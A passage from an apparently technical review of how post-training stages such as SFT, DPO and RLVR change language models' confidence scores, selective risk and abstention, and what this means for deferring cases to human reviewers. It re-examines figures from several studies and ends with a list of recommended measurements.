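| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 7.8% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.0% | 39.6% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

For Mistral-7B, coverage grew by a factor of 2.2 and selective risk by a factor of 6.3, which multiply to give the 14-fold increase in confident errors. Someone who tracked only coverage, the share of cases handled automatically, would think the system had improved.

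In the insurer example from the first section, an error costs 100 and a review costs 5. On 1,000 questions, the base version of Mistral-7B would answer 111 and get 4 of them wrong, for a total cost of about 4,900 including reviews of the rest. The instruct version would answer 247 and get 61 wrong, for a total of about 9,900. Reviewing all 1,000 questions would cost 5,000, so using the instruct version with the threshold left at 0.95 would cost about twice as much as having no automation.

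### How well the result holds up

Lower accuracy explains little of the increase in confidently wrong answers. The instruct models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the base models in this comparison, which gave them more chances to be confidently wrong. But Mistral-7B's instruct version gave only 22% more wrong answers than its base version, while the share of wrong answers that passed the confidence threshold rose from 0.9% to 10.5%.

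The signal is an average per token, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of being right. A three-token answer that averages 0.95 has a total probability of 0.86, so even a calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of three-token answers at the threshold. LLaMA-3.1-8B's selective risk of 10.7% is within that limit, but Mistral-7B's 24.8% is well above it.

The share of Mistral-7B's right answers that passed the threshold also rose, from 20% to 45%. If tuning had raised every score without changing the order, more right and more wrong answers would have passed, and a higher threshold would restore the old error rate. Ruling this out requires comparing the two versions at the same coverage, which Huang and colleagues don't do. They do report results for the top-scoring 70% of the instruct model's confident answers. At that cutoff, coverage is about 17% and 21% of the answers are wrong,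 compared with 3.9% for the base model at 11% coverage. The gap is large enough to suggest that tuning also worsened the ranking among the highest scores, and that raising the threshold would recover only part of the loss.

The paper's tables differ on how much post-training increases confident errors. For Qwen3-8B, the main table lists 50 before post-training and 1,768 after, a ratio of 35. A second table, on the same questions, lists 92 and 924, a ratio of 10. For Mistral-7B, the ratio is 14 in the main table and 26 in the second. A breakdown by dataset matches the second table and shows the instruct models as more accurate than the base models, whereas the main table shows them as less accurate. Selective risk rises sharply whichever counts are used, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. In the breakdown, selective risk rises from 1.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B,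 from 1.3% to 8.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 0.3% to 6.1% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

The base models received an instruction and two worked examples before each question. The instruct models received the same instruction in their chat format, without examples. To find out how much the format mattered, Huang and colleagues also gave three instruct models a prompt with no chat formatting.

| Model | Base, with examples | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, bare prompt |
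|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even with the bare prompt, the instruct models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the chat format can't explain the whole increase. But switching to the bare prompt removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes in the models' weights account for most of the increase.

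The control is also imperfect. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the one for base models, but the templates in its appendix show that the bare prompt lacked the base prompt's instruction and examples. An instruct model might word its answers differently without them, and that alone could change the average token probability. A cleaner test would have given the base and instruct models the same text.

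### Which stage of training does the damage

Huang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a post-trained version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, to separate the effects of the training stages. Its developers published the model after each stage. Its answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, so the scores are comparable. Coverage and selective risk at the 0.95 threshold can be calculated from the reported shares of confident right and wrong answers.

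| Stage | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 14% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 24% | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 28% | 13.5% |

Every stage raised both figures. SFT raised selective risk about as much as DPO did, whereas in Nakkiran and colleagues' test of Mistral-7B, the damage came with DPO.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that SFT on instructions significantly damaged calibration, and that three epochs (passes through the training data) of RLHF afterwards did no significant further harm. The damage from SFT was greater with longer training and with poorly distributed synthetic data, and smaller when training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. These conditions may explain some of the disagreement, since Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't cover models that have trained too long.

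In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of DPO, Huang and colleagues used it to train the instruct version of Mistral-7B further on 3,000 preference pairs. Under their test conditions, the model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, 1,630 after one epoch, and 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.8%. The increase fits the earlier account of how repeated DPO passes widen the margin. The small change after one epoch suggests that a short round of preference tuning may do little harm to a model that has already been through post-training.

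A threshold can also send too many answers to review. Huang and colleagues tested another series built on Mistral-7B, in which the SFT version answered in sentences of about ten tokens instead of a bare name. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have many plausible alternatives, so they lowered the average probability. Only 0.4% of the answers reached 0.95, so a system with that threshold would have sent nearly every question to a reviewer. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT version made 1,473 confident errors, compared with 1,341 for the base model. The low scores came from the wording of the answers, not from lower confidence in the facts.

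### Whether repeated sampling catches confident errors

One safeguard is to ask the model again and see whether its answer changes. Huang and colleagues sampled ten answers for each confident error, and in 68% of cases the instruct models kept giving the same wrong name. They report that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, close to chance, in instruct models.

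The paper does not break this pair of figures down by model, and its detailed tables on sampling cover only answers that already had a token probability of at least 0.95. Repeated samples of such answers will mostly agree, which leaves little disagreement to measure. For example, a model that gives each token of a three-token answer a probability of 0.95 should write the same answer again about 86% of the time, whether or not the answer is true. The near-chance result is good evidence that sampling adds little for answers that have already passed a token-probability check, but much weaker evidence about sampling as the main signal on all of a tuned model's answers.

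Among these high-scoring answers, token probability did better than sample agreement, with an AUROC of 0.66 versus 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 versus 0.52 for Qwen3-8B.

In a more practical test, a system withheld an answer when fewer than three of five samples agreed. This removed 1.5% to 6.3% of the confident errors in four instruct models. Rerunning the models without the check removed 0.5% to 3.7%, so the check itself contributed even less than the first range suggests.

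Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the safeguards they tried at answer time helps much, but this conclusion depends on their requirement that a safeguard keep at least 97% of the confident right answers. A deferral system may have no reason to follow that rule, because sending a right answer to a reviewer costs only the price of the review. One safeguard withheld answers when the model's token probabilities were too spread out. At its stricter setting, it caught 42% of Mistral-7B's confident errors but withheld 16.5% of the confident right answers, so the paper counts it as a failure. The main table has about three confident right answers for each confident error. With 300 right answers and 100 errors, the insurer would save 95 on each of the 42 errors caught, or 3,990 in total, and spend 5 on each of about 50 unnecessary reviews, or 250 in total.

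### Studies that point the other way

Post-training doesn't always make ranking worse. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two coding models on 378 short Python tasks. The study counted a program as correct if it passed the task's tests, and used average token probability as the confidence signal.

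For DeepSeek-Coder, AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. The base model had given failing programs slightly higher confidence than passing ones, and tuning reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 0.04 to 0.21. For OpenCoder, AUROC went from 0.52 to 0.51, and the interval included both a modest gain and a modest loss.

Both models nevertheless became more confident in programs that failed. OpenCoder's average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, so a threshold of 0.90 would reject a failing program with average confidence from the base model but accept one from the tuned model. DeepSeek-Coder's results show that a model can rank its answers better after tuning and still need a new threshold.

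The improved ranking was still poor. On a harder set of 1,140 tasks, Rathnasuriya and Yang tested only tuned models and looked at the 10% of programs in which each model was most confident. For two of the four models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, none of those programs passed. Accepting only these models' most confident programs would therefore have given worse results than picking programs at random, since the two models passed 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks overall.

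*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) reports that the instruct version of Llama-3.2-3B was better calibrated than the base version on 500 grade-school mathematics problems, with an ECE of 0.28 compared with 0.65. The paper doesn't specify which confidence signal it used to calculate ECE, and higher accuracy alone could explain the improvement. A model that always states 0.90 confidence has an ECE of 0.65 if it gets 25% of the answers right and 0.28 if it gets 62% right, but its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

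SFT on a single task also has mixed effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, and tracked 12 confidence signals. It scored each signal by how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as a system rejects the least confident ones. The score is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for random rejection, and negative if the signal does worse than random. Across the 216 combinations of model, task and signal, the score fell in 112 and rose in 104 after fine-tuning.

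This even split may be an artefact. A confident model should have high token probability and low entropy. In nearly every combination in the paper's results, the change for entropy is almost equal in size to the change for token probability, but opposite in sign. This would happen if the analysis had treated high entropy as high confidence. Each improvement in one signal would then appear as a deterioration in the other, so the total numbers of improvements and deteriorations would be nearly equal whatever SFT did.

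The results for token probability alone don't have this problem. Its ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including all six for reading comprehension, but got worse on mathematics in four of the six models. Model size and good results on another dataset were little help in predicting whether the ranking would improve. After the same models were fine-tuned on a set of common misconceptions, AUROC for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 0.69 to 0.55.

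The study also found that training LLaMA-3.1-8B on reading comprehension beyond the first epoch raised confidence while lowering quality on 51% of test questions. A signal's score could drop by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, so two versions of a model from the same training run can need different thresholds.

Models that answer questions about images show no consistent pattern either. On one benchmark in *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), ECE rose from 0.075 to 0.105 between two training stages of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. It was about 0.07 for both Qwen-VL and its chat version.

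These studies disagree about ranking and ECE, but confidence on wrong outputs usually rose where they reported it. That rise is enough to make an old threshold unsafe. Whether a new threshold can fix the problem depends on ranking, which has to be measured for each model and task.

### What to measure

A team that wants to know how training changed its own model can run both versions on the same graded cases and take these measurements:

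- **Right and wrong answers on each side of the current threshold.** Huang and colleagues' four counts are enough to calculate accuracy, coverage and selective risk. The number of confident errors alone can't show whether the model accepts more cases or makes more mistakes among those it accepts.

- **Selective risk at equal coverage.** Set the new model's threshold so that it accepts the same share of cases as the old one, then compare the error rates. If the new model is at least as good, the old threshold was the problem and a new one will fix it. If it is worse, either its ranking or its accuracy has declined.

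- **AUROC on all answers, and again on the accepted ones.** A signal can separate easy questions from hard ones and still fail among its highest scores, where the system acts without review. The second figure also shows whether an additional check, such as sampling, would catch anything that the first signal missed.

- **A confidence interval for the change in AUROC.** Rathnasuriya and Yang drew random sets of tasks with replacement, used the same tasks for both versions of a model, and recalculated the difference each time. With 378 tasks, their intervals were about 0.16 wide, so a change of a few hundredths could easily have been chance.

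- **The share of answers with the highest possible score.** According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A system using GPT-4o Mini's raw score would have to accept at least 45.7% of the questions or none.

- **Answer length and prompt format.** Give both versions the same prompt, then repeat the test with the prompt each will have in production. Record the average number of tokens in right and wrong answers. If the scores change along with the length, score only the tokens that contain the answer.

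- **A sample of confident errors, read by a person.** A grading program can mistake an unlisted nickname for an error. Huang and colleagues' check of 500 cases found only seven doubtful ones, but their questions had short answers and long lists of accepted names. Claim decisions, summaries and code reviews are harder to grade, and a small rate of grading mistakes can distort the results when a system aims for an error rate of 5% or less.

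## Testing the confidence of a model trained by RL on checkable answers

To isolate the effect of RLVR on confidence, researchers need a model that has had no other post-training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* as a baseline for a new reward that also scores stated confidence. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model using GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty.

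### Stated confidence

The first training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which ask a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. The model never wrote a confidence number during training, but at test time the prompt asked both versions of the model for one.

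| Test questions | Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | After RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The trained model seems to have stated full or nearly full confidence in every answer, so the fall in ECE on HotpotQA probably doesn't reflect better calibration. Its ECE and Brier score on that dataset are both 0.37, the same as its error rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On the other six datasets, ECE and the Brier score are both 0.46, again equal to the error rate. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly these figures, along with an AUROC of 0.50.

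The base model was already close to that. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.93 on both sets of questions. Training raised this by about 0.07. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 0.23, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the gap grew. A team that tracked only ECE on the training task would conclude that RLVR had improved the confidence signal, even though training had removed the signal's already slight ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

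A second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave a similar result. Accuracy on three mathematics datasets rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but AUROC also fell, from 0.56 to 0.47.

Prompting the HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number improved its calibration only a little. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets, while the average HotpotQA response grew from 92 tokens to 224.

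### Token probability

The same trained model's token probabilities were a better signal than its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in its final answer, leaving out the reasoning. This score had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.60 on the six other datasets, and for the model trained on mathematics it was only 0.52 on mathematics problems.

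A second model, fine-tuned on graded mathematics solutions to predict whether each was right, reached 0.78, so right and wrong solutions did differ despite the weak result. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model usually settles on its answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer tokens that follow. The HotpotQA figures fit this explanation, since an accuracy of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.36 imply an average answer probability of about 0.99. At least four in five answers must then score above 0.95, so a threshold of 0.95 would defer few cases. Deferring more would require a threshold much closer to 1.

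Damani and colleagues don't report token-probability results for the base model, so their experiment can't show whether RLVR improved or damaged this signal. Ma and colleagues do report results from before and after their GRPO run, which trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its thinking mode, which produces long reasoning, turned off. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so the results show the effect of additional RL.

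During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.03). A threshold of 0.95 would have been about one standard deviation above the average at the start and about one below it at the end, so a system that kept this threshold would have gone from deferring most answers to accepting most of them.

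Ma and colleagues also report a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in overconfidence error, which resembles ECE but counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. They present these as results on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and don't name the confidence signal. In their main results, however, the same figures are for token probability averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The table below gives the averages for both signals. Two averages printed in the paper, an ECE of 0.248 and an AUROC of 0.796, don't match its results for the individual benchmarks, so the table uses recalculated values of 0.263 and 0.776.

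| Signal | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The reported rise in overconfidence therefore applies to token probability. Stated confidence became less overconfident by the same measure, probably because accuracy rose while the stated numbers had little room to increase. But stated confidence also lost most of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, while token probability lost little of that ability.

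(Under the paper's definition, the overconfidence error could never be larger than ECE, but for token probability it is. The calculation probably averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins.)

The source of the confidence curve is less clear. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. After training, accuracy on AIME24 was about 42%, so an average confidence of 0.98 would require an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper lists an ECE of 0.37 for token probability and 0.52 for stated confidence. The curve must come from different questions or a different calculation, perhaps an average over every token of the response. The curve is good evidence that confidence rose and bunched together, but an operator shouldn't use its values to choose a threshold.

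Ranking can also improve. Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment on programming tasks, and AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, from 0.63 to 0.69, 0.66 to 0.79 and 0.80 to 0.82. The overconfidence error also rose on all three. DeepSeek-Coder showed the same combination after instruction tuning.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that reasons step by step produces token probabilities throughout its response, and a system can read them at any point. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested whether the timing matters. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems:

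- The SFT version learned from correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model.
- The RLVR version used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward.
- The distilled version wrote its own solutions, and the larger model supplied target probabilities for each token.

Their signal takes the 20 most likely candidates for the next token and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. A high score means that one token has most of the probability and the rest have little. If the top candidate has probability 0.99 and the other 19 share the remaining 0.01 equally, the score is 7.2. If the top candidate has 0.50 and the others share the rest equally, it is 3.5. The score isn't a probability, so it has no ECE, but it can rank questions or answers.

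To measure confidence before reasoning, Li and colleagues took the score for the first token of the response and checked whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of many sampled answers was right. To measure confidence after reasoning, they averaged the score over each complete solution. They sampled 256 solutions per problem, kept the most confident 10%, and took a vote among those.

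| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Distilled | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| RLVR | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

After RLVR, the first-token confidence score was higher on problems the model went on to fail than on those it solved. A router that sent low-scoring questions to a stronger model would have escalated the easier problems and kept the harder ones.

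An AUROC of 0.32 is still informative, because reversing the score would give 0.68, higher than for any other version. But the AUROC was 0.18 on one benchmark, 0.26 on another and 0.46, close to chance, on a third, so an engineer would have to confirm the direction on the system's own questions before relying on it. The first token is also usually just an opening word, so its score may reflect how uniform the model's openings have become. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives another reason to distrust the score, since a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

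Once the reasoning was complete, the RLVR version had the most useful confidence of the four. Filtering by confidence raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the SFT and distilled versions by about 5 points. The largest gain, from 29.3% to 40.7% on AIME 2025, amounts to three or four problems out of 30. The gain on MATH500, from 83.2% to 86.7%, is smaller but was measured on 500 problems.

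The token scores partly explain this. On AIME 2024, right and wrong solutions from the RLVR version had almost the same confidence at the start, and the gap widened as the model committed to an approach. In the distilled version, the order reversed partway through, and wrong solutions ended with higher confidence than right ones. Using only the last 40% of each RLVR solution raised the filtered accuracy slightly, to 63.3%.

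This experiment used the signal to choose among solutions to the same problem, whereas a deferral system has to compare answers to different problems. A model could score its right solutions above its wrong ones on every problem and still score its wrong answers to one type of problem above its right answers to another. When Li and colleagues pooled solutions across AIME 2024, right and wrong solutions were most clearly separated for the RLVR version. This result is encouraging for deferral, but it covers only 30 problems, all in mathematics.

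### Fewer admissions of uncertainty

Some systems defer a case when the model writes "I don't know" or asks for missing information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this behaviour in *AbstentionBench*, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. To create unanswerable mathematics and science questions, they deleted the information that came before the final question. A judge model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, decided whether each response abstained.

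Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the instruct models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models had the most training. When one of the reasoning models could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often or less.

The two models behind the 24% figure, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, learned to reason through SFT on solutions written by other reasoning models, so the figure does not show an effect of reinforcement learning. The evidence on RLVR comes from a separate test of Tülu 3, the series that Huang and colleagues also used. In that test, abstention generally increased through SFT and DPO, then decreased after RLVR. The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention fell sharply during SFT.

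Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions each model left unanswered. They calculated accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence only on questions that every model in a group attempted.

| Group | Model | Unanswered | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
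| | Reasoning SFT | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| | Reasoning RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| | Reasoning RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (instruct) | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| | R1 (reasoning) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The number of questions differs between groups, so the counts are comparable only within a group. Tu and colleagues present the drop in unanswered questions as a downside of RLVR, though they add that reasoning-heavy SFT can have the same effect. In both Qwen groups, SFT accounts for nearly all of the drop. At 32B, SFT cut the number of unanswered questions by 2,416 and RL by another 13. The DeepSeek comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RL, because R1's training combined them.

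A system that deferred only when the 32B model declined to answer would send 2,492 questions to a reviewer before reasoning training and 63 after it. The model was no more accurate after training on the questions that all three versions attempted, and it got about five in six of them wrong.

R1 is an exception because higher accuracy can't explain all of its improvement in calibration over V3. Its accuracy was 7 percentage points higher, while its ECE was 18 points lower. If both models were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence fell from about 0.77 for V3 to about 0.66 for R1, even though R1 attempted more questions.

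Models that answer an unanswerable question may still have detected that it is unanswerable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or unrealistic conditions. The prompt invited them to answer "I don't know", but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. In the other cases they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted models that were reasoning without making progress and asked for an immediate answer, the models could correctly answer "I don't know" in more than half of these cases.

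Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. By the end of the reasoning, most could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning text contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. A system that reads only the final answer misses these signals. Reading the reasoning as well recovers some of them, but also flags more questions the model could have answered.

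### Less variety between attempts

Sample agreement works only if a model's attempts differ when it is unsure. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how post-training changes how much a model's attempts vary. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks of tasks that take several steps of tool use, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. Each model attempted each task 128 times.

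For Gemma 4 31B on the shopping tasks, the results split as follows:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model much more likely to get the same result across attempts at the same task, whether it succeeded or failed. The base model solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once, while the post-trained model solved 56.0%.

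The sharpening tax summarises this change in one number. Each model is scored on how much it gains from retrying tasks it fails on its first attempt, and the tax is the base model's average score minus the post-trained model's. A task's score is the number of failures before the first success divided by the maximum possible, or 0 if the task is never solved. With a budget of five attempts, a task first solved on the third scores 2/4. If a base model solves four of its ten initial failures on the third attempt and never solves the rest, its average is 0.2. If the post-trained model does so for only one of its five initial failures, its average is 0.1, and the tax is 0.1. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

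These pairs are released models, so comparing them measures the combined effect of all the stages of post-training. The base models also had extra software that accepted loosely formatted tool calls, and the post-trained models didn't. In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of RL, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, with two RL algorithms. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how often the model would solve a task within 127 more attempts after failing the first.

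| Game | Version | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 128 attempts | Recovered after a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Before RL | 20.7% | 76.6% | 70% |
| Sokoban | After PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 16% |
| Sokoban | After GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 30% |
| FrozenLake | Before RL | 26.3% | 89.1% | 85% |
| FrozenLake | After PPO | 63.7% | 74.1% | 29% |
| FrozenLake | After GRPO | 63.4% | 77.8% | 39% |

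Retries help much less after a model has been trained with RL, so a system that retries several times before escalating may save money by escalating sooner when the first attempt fails.

The effect on sample agreement is less certain, because Oh and colleagues counted successes but did not measure whether failed attempts resembled each other. A model that fails 128 times in different ways would still show low agreement, so the system would defer the task. But the entropy of the model's token probabilities fell steadily during the PPO run on FrozenLake, and Oh and colleagues conclude that the model converged on a few sequences of moves. Its failures may therefore have become more alike too.

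### Why some reasoning models state confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Damani and colleagues. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary instruct models built on the same four 32-billion-parameter models. The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, had an ECE of 0.042. For the GLM-4 pair, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.78. Accuracy was almost the same within each pair, so it can't explain the improvements.

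The results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset. One set was probably copied from the other by mistake. Leaving it out would make the count 27 of 30, so the overall finding doesn't depend on it.

The studies differ in their starting models, their training and the signals they read:

| Study | Change | Signal | AUROC |
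|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 7B base model to RLVR | Stated, HotpotQA | 0.54 to 0.50 |
| Ma and colleagues | 8B post-trained model to further RLVR | Stated, mathematics | 0.61 to 0.53 |
| Ma and colleagues | Same | Token probability, mathematics | 0.78 to 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues | 7B instruct model to RLVR | First token, mathematics | 0.59 to 0.32 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 32B instruct model to reasoning SFT | Stated, TriviaQA | 0.77 to 0.78 |
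| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning SFT to further RL | Stated, TriviaQA | 0.78 to 0.80 |

The type of training accounts for much of the disagreement. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason through SFT, so comparing it with an instruct model doesn't measure the effect of RLVR. The best test of RL in Yoon and colleagues' data is OR1-Preview, which is R1-Distill-Qwen trained further with RL. After that training, AUROC was higher on four datasets and lower on two, and no change was larger than 0.06. ECE rose slightly on the two factual datasets. In Tu and colleagues' results, RL after reasoning SFT also changed ECE very little. RL seems to do less harm to stated confidence in a model that has already learned to reason at length.

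Of the comparison models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the two highest confidence ranges, which left plenty of room for improvement. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider spread of values but rarely went below 55%.

The prompts also gave the models very different opportunities to express doubt. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model wrote an average of 92 tokens. Yoon and colleagues told their models to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and then to choose one of ten labelled confidence ranges. When a reasoning model tended to skip the reasoning about confidence, Yoon and colleagues inserted an opening sentence to make it do that step.

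Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning mattered by editing R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on TriviaQA and asking the model again for its answer and confidence.

| Reasoning the model received | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
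| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives to the answer helped more than reflecting on confidence. This fits Damani and colleagues' finding that a prompt to analyse uncertainty helped only slightly. Removing the hedges made calibration worse but ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, because the model then chose almost only 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right. A deferral system with a well-placed threshold would do better with these scores, despite their worse calibration.

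Yoon and colleagues also showed instruct models three examples of long reasoning in the prompt, without further training. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.63 to 0.80. This is strong evidence that the reasoning itself improves stated confidence, whatever training produced it. A reasoning model may therefore lose its advantage if an operator shortens its reasoning to save money.

Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. The models whose stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones after RLVR had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models over instruct models grew with size. Making a model reason for longer than it normally would didn't reliably improve its calibration further.

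## Estimating what a human review queue loses

When a confidence signal gets worse, more wrong answers go out unreviewed if the number of reviewers is fixed. If the operator instead fixes a limit on errors, more cases must go to review, sometimes all of them.

Luo and colleagues provide figures for both calculations. They compared the Qwen2.5-7B base model with three trained versions. One was trained with ordinary RLVR, and the rewards for the other two also depended on stated confidence. Of those two methods, RLCR (from Damani and colleagues) rewards calibration, and RLSR rewards higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The main results measure confidence by the number each version output with its answer.

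### Errors that get past a fixed number of reviewers

The table gives the AURC, or average selective risk, for two training runs. Lower is better.

| Training data | Test questions | Base | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Same kind | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
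| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The RLVR-trained model did better than the base model on questions like those in its training data and worse on others. Luo and colleagues suspect that it partly overfitted to its training questions.

AURC also depends on accuracy, so a better way to test the ranking is to check whether accuracy rises as the system becomes more selective. On the six other datasets, the base model was right on 54.9% of its most confident half of answers and 59.1% of its most confident tenth. The RLVR version was right on 53.1% and 52.6%. After mathematics training, the corresponding figures on other datasets were 46.7% and 46.4%. Outside the training domain, selecting answers by the RLVR version's stated confidence worked no better than selecting them at random.

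Even on mathematics, where RLVR cut the AURC from 0.41 to 0.28, the gain came from higher accuracy. The RLVR version was right on 71.5% of the most confident half of its answers and 72.2% of the most confident tenth.

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive from outside the training domain, and reviewers take the least confident 500, 750 or 900. The table shows how many wrong answers would go unreviewed at these accuracies.

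| Training data | Cases reviewed | Base | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 500 | 226 | 235 | 224 | 203 |
| HotpotQA | 750 | 107 | 118 | 114 | 98 |
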